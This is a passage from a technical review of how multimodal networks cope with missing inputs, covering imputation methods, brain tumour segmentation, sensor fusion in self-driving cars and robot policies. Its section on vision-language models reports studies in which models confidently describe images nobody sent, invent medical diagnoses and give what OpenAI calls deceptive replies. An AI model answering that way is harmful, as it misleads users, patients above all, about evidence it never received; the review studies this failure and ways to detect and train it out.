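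Ismkhan and Bouchahcia (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning for Missing Modalities in Multimodal Learning*, choose the borrowed features to suit each case. They cluster the training cases using whichever modalities are available, and measure the distance from a case to a cluster centre only on the modalities they share. To fill a gap, the method tries the features from each centre and keeps the combination closest to any cluster. The encoders don't need retraining, and the cluster centres can come from incomplete cases. They note that methods that retrieve individual neighbours, by contrast, may need complete reference cases at prediction time.

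A cluster centre is still a single average, so it leaves out variation that the neighbour method of Tresp, Neuneier and Ahmad would preserve.

### Generating features by diffusion

Wang, Li and Cui (2023), in *Incomplete Multimodality-Diffused Emotion Recognition*, use a diffusion model to make the generated features resemble real ones. Their method, IMDer, has the following steps:

1. Extract features from the language, video and sound that are available.
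2. Start the missing modality's features as pure noise.
3. Remove the noise in small steps, guided by the available features.
4. Pass the result through a decoder, which training rewards for matching the true features.
5. Feed the real and generated features into a fusion network, which predicts the emotion.

Each denoising step is

$$x(t-\Delta t)=x(t)+\sigma^{2t}\,s\big(x(t),x_{\text{obs}}(t),t\big)\,\Delta t+\sigma^{t}\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon .$$

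The trained network s estimates which direction leads to more probable features, given the observed ones. The constant σ sets the amount of noise, and ε is a fresh random draw, so repeated runs give different features. IMDer could therefore supply the multiple draws needed for good calibration, but the published procedure passes only one reconstruction to the fusion network. Training the decoder with squared error also pulls that reconstruction towards an average.

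The table shows how often IMDer correctly classified opinions as positive or negative in two sets of online videos, CMU-MOSI and the larger CMU-MOSEI.

| Real inputs available | CMU-MOSI | CMU-MOSEI |
|---|---|---|
| Language, video and sound | 85.7% | 85.1% |
| Language only | 84.8% | 84.5% |
| Video and sound only | 63.6% | 64.9% |

IMDer loses almost nothing when video and sound are missing, but about 20 points when language is missing. Its generated features still overlapped closely with real ones in two-dimensional plots, so features can evidently have a realistic overall distribution and be wrong for the individual speaker. Some of that loss must be unavoidable, but how much is unknown because Wang and colleagues don't report results for a network trained only on video and sound.

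An ablation of IMDer gives the best evidence that generating the missing input helps. Averaged over missing rates from 0% to 70% on CMU-MOSI, accuracy was 74.5% without the diffusion model or the decoder, 75.8% with only the decoder, 77.8% with only the diffusion model, and 79.6% with both. However, Rheude and colleagues later found that IMDer did not reliably beat a simple baseline. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the repeated denoising may be too slow for real-time use. *RoHyDR* (2025) also uses diffusion for this task and adds adversarial training to recover the combined representation of all the modalities.

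### Faithful or useful?

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TWIN-MoE*, explicitly do not try to recover the true missing input. Their method, TWIN, starts from the average features μ of the missing modality and shifts them in a direction r predicted from the inputs that remain:

$$\hat h=\mu+\sigma\odot\frac{R\,r}{\sqrt{R^2+\lVert r\rVert^2}} .$$

Here σ is the spread of each feature, ⊙ multiplies the two lists element by element, and R is a radius that contains 80% of recently observed features. The shift stays within that radius however large r is, so the network doesn't receive features far from any it was trained on. In a routed-expert network, TWIN then adjusts the estimate using features of the same case that the router sent to the same expert.

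On intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, TWIN predicted death in hospital with an F1 score of 49.8, compared with 45.1 for the best competing method. On CMU-MOSEI with half of the inputs missing, it scored 49.8 and the best competitor 47.3. With nothing missing, its lead was only 0.9 points, so most of its advantage on that dataset seems to come from handling the gaps. Text had the largest reconstruction error, as expected for an informative modality.

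Zheng and colleagues also prove that using features from the same expert gives a smaller upper bound on the worst-case reconstruction error than using features from all experts, but this doesn't guarantee a lower typical error. In the classification test with simple averaging, the two choices scored 46.2 and 45.4, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply reconstruction to diagnosis in *CERD*. They used ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease in which nearly 30% of the modality measurements are missing, and ABCD, a study of adolescents from which they predicted the severity of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. CERD generates the missing features from the patient's other data, tags them as generated, and learns how much weight to give them. The table compares ways of filling in missing features, all tested in the same network, by F1 score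 averaged over three diagnostic classes.

| What fills the gap | ADNI | ABCD |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trained to match the direction of the true features | 64.56 | 52.04 |
| Generator trained to match their exact values | 61.70 | 49.87 |
| Zeros in place of features | 62.82 | 49.61 |
| Training-set average | 62.37 | 49.08 |
| Multiple imputation, five versions | 61.65 | 49.55 |

The generator trained on exact values produced more faithful reconstructions but worse diagnoses, and on ADNI it did worse than filling with zeros. This is consistent with the theory, since the classifier was trained on the filled data and could adapt to a crude placeholder. The ranking is uncertain because the scores are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 2.3 points, about the size of the generator's lead over filling with the training-set average. F1 depends only on the predicted class,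 so it can't show whether the five versions in multiple imputation gave better-calibrated probabilities.

Tagging the generated features had a small effect on accuracy. Removing the tags and the reliability weights lowered F1 by 0.62 points on ADNI and 0.76 on ABCD. CERD also calculates how much each modality contributed to a diagnosis. When Wan and colleagues hid the genetic data of ADNI participants, the share credited to genetics fell from 27.5% to 16.8%. The remaining 16.8% comes from the scans, clinical assessments and laboratory samples CERD used to generate the genetic features, so a doctor who took it as genetic evidence would be counting the same data twice.

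## What do vision-language models do when no image is supplied?

Vision-language models take images and text as input and write text in reply. When the image is missing, they often answer as if it were there, and may describe it in detail. Unlike a joint encoder, they usually don't need a placeholder for the missing image, so the input and output can both look normal.

### How an image enters the model

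A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, each represented by a list of numbers. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, describe the standard way to add images. A vision encoder extracts features from small patches of the picture, and a learned projection converts them into lists of numbers that the language model can process like words. In the models they tested, these image tokens come before the user's question. The model then writes its reply one token at a time, using the probabilities

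$$p(y_k\mid v_1,\dots,v_N,\;t_1,\dots,t_M,\;y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}),$$

where the v's are image tokens, the t's are text tokens, and the y's are the tokens of the reply.

If an upload fails, the v's drop out, leaving an ordinary text prompt of a kind the language model processed in huge numbers during training. The model can compute the next token as usual, so the missing image does not itself trigger an error.

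Supplying a black image differs from supplying no image, because a black image still produces image tokens and so acts as a placeholder. Several of the studies below used black images, so their results may not carry over exactly to prompts without an image.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) coined the term *mirage* for a reply that describes a non-existent image without expressing doubt. To measure how often this happens, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", in 20 categories. They sent each question, with no image or instructions, to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

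Averaged over the categories, every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

GPT-5 judged the replies, with instructions to check only whether each one mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. A confident answer would therefore count as a mirage even if it described nothing visual, so the rates may be somewhat too high.

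Asadi and colleagues found that mirages were less common in the companies' chat products than in models accessed through programming interfaces. But adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt raised the rate in the chat products to about the level seen through the programming interfaces. The line was false, but a real system could create the same mismatch if it records an attachment and then loses the file.

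### Invented findings lean towards disease

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, again without supplying any. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" was among the most common results, but the model diagnosed a disease much more often. Its diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

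The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis" and said that an image was attached, which probably encouraged such answers. People also tend to photograph a mole because it worries them, so disease would be more common in a realistic set of images than in the general population. The experiment included no real images for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much the invented diagnoses differ from those a realistic set would produce.

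The uncertainty is visible only across many replies, as with random reconstructions of a missing scan. A patient who asks once would receive a single confident diagnosis.

### How much of a benchmark score remains

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard benchmarks and tested four models. They used the usual prompts, which name the benchmark and generally tell the model to answer from the image. On average, each model kept 70% to 80% of its normal accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the upper end.

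The table covers the three benchmarks for which the paper also gives counts of correct answers. MicroVQA is about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM is about medicine, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects. The last column gives accuracy with images after filtering with B-Clean, which is described below.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
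| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
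| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

The paper states that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. But in its own results, Gemini-3-Pro gained more from images than it scored without them on two benchmarks. It scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them on MicroVQA, and scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points on MedXpertQA-MM.

The share of its score that a model keeps without images overstates how much the questions reveal, because some right answers are lucky guesses. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.1% on MMStar, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, and 26.6% with the images removed. The second score is 43% of the first, but only 1.6 percentage points above the 25% expected from random guessing.

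The models in the table kept between 47% and 75% of their scores without images. Subtracting the score expected from random guessing (20% with five options, 25% with four) lowers that range to between 25% and 64%. Guessing probably also inflates the medical averages, since one medical benchmark, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions.

In a more extreme test, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA. On the held-out test set, it outscored all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. To score this well without images, the model must have inferred many of the answers from the wording of the questions. It had the advantage of training on questions from the same source, so the comparison was not a fair test of medical skill.

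Other benchmarks are much harder to answer without the images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that removing the images lowered six open models' scores on the basic questions by 34 to 61 percentage points. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark covering many subjects, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 45.2% to 20.4%. By contrast, pictures made almost no difference on *NepOOC-M* (2026), which tests whether a caption belongs with its picture. A text-only network scored 94.65, and a network that also received the picture scored 94.56. Swapping the test pictures or replacing them with black ones confirmed that the second network did not depend on them.

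### Telling a model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with this prompt, and also left out the image without telling the model it was missing. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt told the model to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

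The model had the same evidence about each question in both conditions, so its lower score when told to guess was avoidable. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess uses a more cautious strategy, while a model that proceeds as if it had the image also exploits hidden patterns in the questions. Describing an imagined image might also help, as written reasoning does, by bringing up details that tend to accompany the right answer. The experiment used only one model and one wording, so it can't separate these explanations. Either way, asking models to guess probably underestimates how well they can score on a benchmark without its images.

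### What B-Clean removes

*B-Clean*, the filter that Asadi and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with images.

The filter removed 77% of MicroVQA, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75% of MMMU-Pro. Much of this would happen even on a benchmark with no leaks. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right by luck on 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option questions.

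The filter also removes questions whose text suggests the right answer but keeps those whose text suggests a wrong one. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the filtered set therefore partly measures whether a model can answer correctly despite misleading text. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute measures.

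After filtering, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks, and no other rankings changed. Their filtered scores on those two benchmarks were one or two points apart, a difference of about five questions on one and ten on the other. Gemini-3-Pro ranked first on all three benchmarks before and after filtering.

### Leaky questions and invented images

If a model scores high without images, the benchmark is flawed. A model should use a patient's history when it makes one diagnosis likely, and a good reply would be that the scan is missing but the history suggests pneumonia. A model that describes the missing scan is at fault, even if its diagnosis is right.

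A benchmark's questions can be answerable without their images, and a model can answer as if an image supported a question when it doesn't. Either fault can occur without the other. Models score near chance on MMStar without the images, so the question text gives away almost nothing. Yet *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) found that a model still answered as if the image supported the question in 38% of MMStar cases with a blank or wrong image.

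### Two kinds of mirage?

Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that mirages have two causes. In a *textual-bias* mirage, the model takes its answer from the question and ignores visual information. In a *spurious-image* mirage, its internal activations represent visual content that isn't there, and it bases its answer on that content. Cleaning up the wording of questions could address textual bias, but probably not spurious images.

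They looked for evidence in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct:

1. Write four paraphrases of each benchmark question.
2. Collect a reply to every version with the image and another without it.
3. Label the reply with the image "mirage-like" if the reply without it gives the same answer in similar words. Label it "non-mirage-like" if the reply without the image says that the image is missing.
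4. Find questions for which different paraphrases produced both labels, and pair the two replies.
5. Train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the activations.

The pairing keeps the image and the meaning of the question the same, so the probe can't succeed just by recognising the topic. On radiology questions from VQA-RAD, linear probes on each model's main internal representation were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA was between 57% and 68%. A classifier that used only the words of the replies did worse in each case.

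Ben-Levi and colleagues attribute the difference between benchmarks to the mix of mirages in each. VQA-RAD questions are short and contain few clues, so its mirages should mostly involve spurious images. The other two benchmarks would contain both kinds, which would be harder to separate from ordinary replies with a single probe. To support this explanation, they measured how much the question text changed Ovis's log-probability for the right answer. The average change was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro, +0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD.

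A more direct check did not support this account. If mixed causes were lowering the probes' accuracy, training them only on questions that a person would need the image to answer should have raised it, but it stayed at about 58%. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that people and models may differ in which questions they need an image for. They describe the two causes as a hypothesis that still needs causal tests.

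The labels are also only a proxy, because a reply counts as mirage-like even if the model used the image properly and gave the same answer it would have guessed from the text. This matters most for the probes with the highest published accuracies, 97% or more. They used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and the mirage-like label requires the replies in those two conditions to be similar. Similar replies should produce similar activations, so these probes may partly be detecting the similarity that defined the label.

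### How this differs from a corrupted encoder

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the training objective, in terms that also fit the joint VAEs. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. They prove that the best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model overall by exactly

$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q),$$

which is the information that the image adds to the question. In the dog-breed task this is 2.30 nats, so training strongly penalises ignoring the photograph. For a leaky question it is close to zero. Like the joint VAEs, these models also get little or no training on missing or wrong images.

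They then suppose that the model fills the gap with images its training data make likely:

$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing)=\int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)\,dv\;\approx\;p(a\mid q,v^{\star}),$$

where v* is the most likely image for the question. The integral is marginalisation, and the error enters with the approximation, which puts a best single guess in place of all the possible images. Gemini-3-Pro's varied diagnoses fit random draws better than a single most likely image, but each reply still rests on one imagined image. No experiment has yet shown that models carry out this calculation internally.

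This failure is harder to notice than the joint VAE's. The VAE's digits were visibly wrong because the zeroed image outweighed the label. When a vision-language model receives no image, no placeholder competes with the text, so the image it invents suits the question, and its reply stays fluent and may be correct. Users see no obvious sign of failure, and a test that scores only accuracy can miss it too.

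### Newer models

A newer model doesn't necessarily produce fewer mirages. When training GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI removed images and other necessary content from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI then tested the model on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. The thinking version of GPT-5 gave deceptive replies 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3.

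The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the rate on a missing-image version of CharXiv rose from 34% for GPT-5.1 to 89% for GPT-5.2 when some prompts had strict output rules, such as returning only an integer. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.2 following the required format instead of declining to answer. But the rate also rose from 34% to 54% under lenient rules, so the format explains only part of the increase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists no section on missing images.

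*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque et al., 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, on questions with black or unrelated images. The paper reports mirages as a share of all inputs, a quarter of which had the correct image. As a share of the invalid inputs alone, the rates were 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi-K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4. The judge again checked replies only for uncertainty, so a reply that accurately described an unrelated image could also count as a mirage.

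Asking the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering reduced these rates to 15%, 16% and 24%. Weaker models benefited much less, and BLIP-2 still accepted every invalid image.

### Training a model to decline

Abstention training applies the idea of modality dropout to vision-language models. Ahmed and colleagues pair each training question with four kinds of image: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field, and a wrong one from a different field. They train the model to answer correctly when it gets the correct image and to refuse otherwise. Before this, they train the projection between the vision encoder and the language model to match questions with their images.

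The mirage rate on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models, some trained with several random seeds. The judge that scored these replies had captions of the actual images, so it did not penalise a model for correctly describing a wrong image. Human checks suggest the judge still overcounted mirages.

The next table shows which training examples mattered for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Here Ahmed and colleagues left out the preliminary matching stage. The first three numeric columns give mirage rates, and the last gives how often the judge decided the model had failed to answer when shown the correct image.

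| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, different field | Unanswered with correct image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

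Ordinary fine-tuning on correct images made mirages almost universal, presumably because every training example rewarded an answer. Adding black images taught the model to refuse black images but little else, and training it to refuse unanswerable questions also transferred poorly. A developer who wants a model to notice a missing image should therefore train it on prompts with no image, a case for which the study doesn't report results.

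The main drawback is that the trained models also refuse some valid images. With the full procedure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused between 3.5% and 25% of them, depending on the random seed. One version of InternVL3-8B refused 44%, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

### Checking that an image arrived

Software can detect a missing image without machine learning by counting the attachments or image tokens before the model answers. The count must come from the data that reached the model, because an upload record could contain the same false "Number of attachments: 1". Miah and colleagues found that simple pixel statistics also catch nearly all black images.

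Checking that the image fits the question is harder. The TC-LIA method uses a frozen CLIP model to measure how closely patches of the image match the question, and how that match changes through the network's layers. Combined with the pixel check, it let through 10% of invalid inputs. The checks took 0.17 seconds per question, compared with 2.7 seconds for the vision-language model. On ReXVQA, however, the matching score was no better than chance at distinguishing the correct chest X-ray from another one.

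Measuring disagreement among several sampled answers worked poorly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.61. Gemini-3-Pro's invented diagnoses varied between runs, but a model can also repeat the same unsupported answer, or vary its answers when the image is valid.

Another check is to run each question with and without its image and compare the replies. Asadi and colleagues recommend this as a routine test and as a safeguard during use. Identical replies suggest that the model may have ignored the image, but they don't prove it, because the text alone may justify the answer.

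Ahmed and colleagues compared abstention training with separate detectors on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Unlike a detector, which can only block answers, training can also change them. The best detectors matched the trained model's mirage rate of about 6%, but the trained model answered 45% of questions with valid images correctly, compared with 38% and 40% for the detectors.

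## What happens in medicine, driving and robotics when a sensor or scan is missing?

When a network that outlines tumours, detects vehicles or moves a robot arm loses some of its inputs, the quality of its output depends far more on which inputs are missing than on how many. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which researchers removed inputs on purpose.

### Brain tumours without the contrast scan

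Hospitals usually image a brain tumour with four MRI sequences (different settings of the same scanner): T1, T2, FLAIR, and a second T1 scan after the patient receives a contrast agent. *Probing and Inducing Clinical Modality Grounding in Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Kumar and Aggarwal, 2026) explains that the contrast scan shows where the tumour has disrupted the barrier between the blood and the brain. Tissue that lights up on this scan is the enhancing tumour. FLAIR shows the swelling around the tumour.

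Networks outline three nested regions. The smallest is the enhancing tumour, the tumour core adds dead and non-enhancing tissue, and the whole tumour adds the swelling. The outlines help doctors plan surgery and aim radiotherapy. The usual score, as in the tests of the routed-expert network SimMLM, is

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|P\cap G|}{|P|+|G|},$$

where P is the region that the network outlines and G is the region that an expert outlined. All the scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

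Kumar and Aggarwal set the contrast scan to zero for three standard networks that had always received all four scans in training. With all four scans, the networks scored between 86 and 89 for enhancing tumour. Without contrast, the scores fell by 80, 84 and 88 points, leaving almost no overlap. The cause is probably the same as in the joint VAEs. A blank contrast scan resembles a real scan of a tumour that took up no contrast, which would have no enhancing tissue to outline. When images are missing, vision-language models tend to err in the other direction, inventing findings that lean towards disease.

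Kumar and Aggarwal treat a large drop as a good sign, because radiologists also rely on the contrast scan for this region. This is a reasonable check of which scan a network uses, but a radiologist without a contrast scan would know it was missing and would not conclude that the tumour had no enhancing part.

### Training for all 15 combinations

*Virtual Nodes Guided Dynamic Graph Neural Network for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on all 15 combinations of the four scans, using 57 test patients from the public BraTS 2018 dataset. The table gives Dice scores for enhancing tumour.

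| Method | All four scans | Contrast scan alone | Other three scans | Average of 15 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-HVED | 69.0 | 57.6 | 32.3 | 46.8 |
| mmFormer | 77.6 | 72.6 | 47.7 | 59.9 |
| M3AE | 75.5 | 73.7 | 44.8 | 59.9 |
| MMCFormer | 80.1 | 79.0 | 50.7 | 64.7 |
| Tao and colleagues | 80.8 | 78.0 | 54.5 | 66.0 |

Scores were much higher when the contrast scan was available, a difference that the averages obscure. Tao and colleagues' method scored between 78.0 and 81.3 in every combination that included the contrast scan, and between 43.9 and 54.5 in every combination without it. SimMLM showed nearly the same pattern.

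The method treats the features of each scan as nodes in a graph. When a scan is missing, the network weakens the links from its nodes to the others almost to zero, so the placeholder has little influence on the real scans. Training also removes up to three scans at random. With both measures, the network scores 54.5 without the contrast scan, whereas the standard networks scored close to zero. About 50 points of the standard networks' drop in score were therefore avoidable, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different editions of BraTS.

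Much of the remaining drop, from 80.8 to 54.5, is probably unavoidable. MMCFormer trains a separate network for each combination of scans, so its scores indicate how well a network can do with the scans that remain, and it scored only 50.7 without contrast. These scores are noisy, though, since for the tumour core its network for T1, T2 and FLAIR scored 67.8, lower than the 74.0 for its network with T1 and T2 alone.

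How informative a scan is depends on the tumour region. With FLAIR alone, Tao and colleagues' method scored 89.0 for the whole tumour but 46.0 for enhancing tumour. Losing the contrast scan lowered its whole-tumour score by only 0.1 points. *D3Seg* (2026) likewise reports that a missing contrast scan mainly harms segmentation of the two inner regions, while a missing FLAIR scan mainly harms the whole-tumour outline.

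The best method with complete scans isn't always the best with incomplete ones. In *Volumetric Latent Diffusion for Brain Tumour Segmentation with Missing Modalities* (2026), a diffusion model scored 95.5 for the whole tumour with all four scans, while UniME, a competing method, scored 93.3. Over all 15 combinations of scans, UniME scored slightly higher (75.4 to 74.7) because the diffusion model did worse than its competitors when the FLAIR scan was missing.

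Other scans can sometimes make up for most of the loss. *Glioma Multimodal MRI Analysis System for Tumor Layered Diagnosis* (2025) reports a tumour-core score of 91.4 with all four scans and 88.2 without the contrast scan. In Tao and colleagues' results, the corresponding score fell from 87.3 to 77.6. The 2025 results cover the tumour core, the swelling and the whole tumour, but not the enhancing tumour, where the contrast scan matters most.

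### Accuracy and fairness in emergency care

Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Multimodal Paradox*, studied hospital records that combine chest X-rays, heart traces, vital signs and other data. Their network predicted whether an emergency patient would be admitted to hospital on one dataset, and whether a patient would need intensive care within 24 hours on another. The system converts every input, including the X-rays, into text and then combines the resulting features.

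At test time, they removed each input at random with a fixed probability. Accuracy fell on both datasets, even when only 10% or 20% of inputs were missing. They report that fairness fell too, on two measures that they calculated separately by race and by gender:

- *Demographic parity* compares the share of each group for whom the model predicts the outcome.
- The *true positive rate* is the share of patients who had the outcome that the model correctly identified.

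The fairness result is harder to interpret than the accuracy result. The paper seems to treat a fall in these rates as a fall in fairness, but fairness in the usual sense depends on the difference between groups. If missing inputs make a model predict the outcome less often for everyone, both rates fall, but the gap between groups could widen, narrow or stay the same. A network that used only the X-rays predicted admission for practically everyone, so its rates were almost identical for white and non-white patients. It was very fair by both measures, yet its area under the ROC curve was 0.513, barely better than chance.

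A test that removes scans at random, at the same rate for every group, also misses the more obvious unfairness that arises when one group lacks scans more often than another. Sampath and colleagues note that some patients lack test results because they couldn't afford or access the tests. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with a scan and 70% without one. If 10% of one group and 40% of another lack the scan, the model is right for 88% of the first group and 82% of the second, even though it treats patients with the same inputs identically.

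### Why hospital scans are not missing at random

Scans are often missing for reasons related to the patient or the hospital. In *Toward Resilient Medical Multimodal AI*, Hou, Moraros and colleagues list broken or unavailable equipment, medical reasons not to scan, and records scattered across institutions. They argue that missing inputs are normal in rural hospitals, community clinics and low-income regions. Tao and colleagues add corrupted images, differences in scanning protocols, and patients whose condition doesn't allow a scan.

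Every patient in the BraTS datasets had all four scans, and researchers simulated missing scans by deleting some. The tests therefore include no patients who actually had to go without contrast. If such patients tend to be sicker, or come from hospitals with older scanners, their remaining scans may also differ from those in the benchmark, and the scores in the table could be too optimistic.

Some medical studies use data with real gaps, including the UK Biobank comparison in which elaborate methods did no better than a simple network. But when a scan doesn't exist, researchers can't measure how much it would have improved the prediction. They can measure this by hiding scans that do exist, but the group of patients is then less realistic.

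### How a car merges cameras and lidar

Cameras capture colour and appearance, while lidar measures distances and shapes precisely. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, describe how BEVFusion, a widely used detector, combines them:

1. One encoder extracts features from the lidar points, and another extracts features from the camera images.
2. The system projects both sets of features onto the same grid, which is a map of the surroundings as seen from above. For the cameras, this means estimating depth.
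3. In each cell of the grid, it joins the lidar features and the camera features end to end.
4. A further network corrects small misalignments and outputs a labelled 3D box for each object.

The standard test uses nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded drives of 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore. The main score is *mean average precision* (mAP), which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects the system finds. mAP is averaged over ten object types and several limits on how far a detection may be from the object's true position.

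In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025), Park, Kim and colleagues deleted either all the lidar points or all the camera images from the validation drives. The table gives mAP on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row comes from the same kind of test by Essl and colleagues.

| Detector | Both sensors | Cameras only | Lidar only |
|---|---|---|---|
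| DETR3D, built for cameras only | – | 34.9 | – |
| CenterPoint, built for lidar only | – | – | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 |

BEVFusion lost about 10 points without cameras and nearly its entire score without lidar. Four other fusion detectors in the same test scored between 0.0 and 0.1 without lidar. DETR3D scored 34.9 using only cameras, so at least that many of the points BEVFusion lost without lidar were avoidable.

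Losing lidar lowers the score more than losing cameras does, partly because lidar directly measures the positions that the score depends on. The rest of the difference comes from how much the fusion network relies on lidar, and training can change that. *MambaFusion* (2026), which dropped sensors at random during training, kept 85% of its mAP without cameras and 67% without lidar. BEVFusion kept about 86% without cameras and less than 1% without lidar. Training with missing sensors therefore seems to have helped with the loss of lidar but made little difference to the loss of cameras, where less of the drop was avoidable.

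### Fault-tolerant detectors

MoME, the design by Park and colleagues, has three decoders, one for lidar features, one for camera features and one for both. A router sends each candidate object to one decoder based on the features around it. The router sent 92% of candidates to the camera decoder when the lidar was missing, and all of them to the lidar decoder when the cameras were missing. Routing added only 4 milliseconds to a processing time of 270 milliseconds.

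CMT, the detector that MoME builds on, was already trained with some sensors missing. MoME scored 4.2 points higher than CMT without lidar and 1.9 points higher without cameras. These gains are small compared with CMT's 38-point lead over BEVFusion without lidar. MoME's router helped more in a partial failure. With the lidar's view limited to 120 degrees, MoME scored 50.6 and CMT scored 43.9.

SB-BEVFusion makes a simpler change, averaging the camera and lidar features when both sensors work and passing on one set unchanged when the other is missing. Essl and colleagues froze the encoders and trained the later layers on an equal mixture of camera-only, lidar-only and combined inputs. Without cameras, the score rose from 56.4 in their own run of BEVFusion to 64.5, so some of that loss was avoidable too. Without lidar, it rose from 1.1 to 20.0, still well below UniBEV's score.

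Developers who can't retrain a detector have fewer options. One is to insert a small correcting network after the existing detector's fusion step, as Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) do in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*. They report a 1.2% improvement when cameras drop out.

All these failures are simulated, but nuScenes also contains real drives in rain and at night. In rain, MoME scored 72.2, the highest of the detectors that Park and colleagues list. At night it scored 43.0, about the same as BEVFusion at 42.8 and below GraphBEV at 45.1. Designs that tolerate a deleted sensor therefore don't necessarily help when a sensor works but delivers poor data. Detectors that use only lidar also scored far lower at night, although lidar supplies its own light, so the night drives are probably harder for other reasons too.

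### Robots that lose a camera mid-task

A *vision-language-action policy* is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 18 tasks in simulated kitchens. The robot has one camera on its wrist and others on its base, which give a wider "third-person" view. Each test had three steps:

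1. Run the policy with all cameras working, in 50 scenes per task, and keep only the scenes in which it succeeds.
2. Restart each of these scenes from the same state with the same random seed.
3. Cut off some or all of the cameras at 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the first run took, and leave them off.

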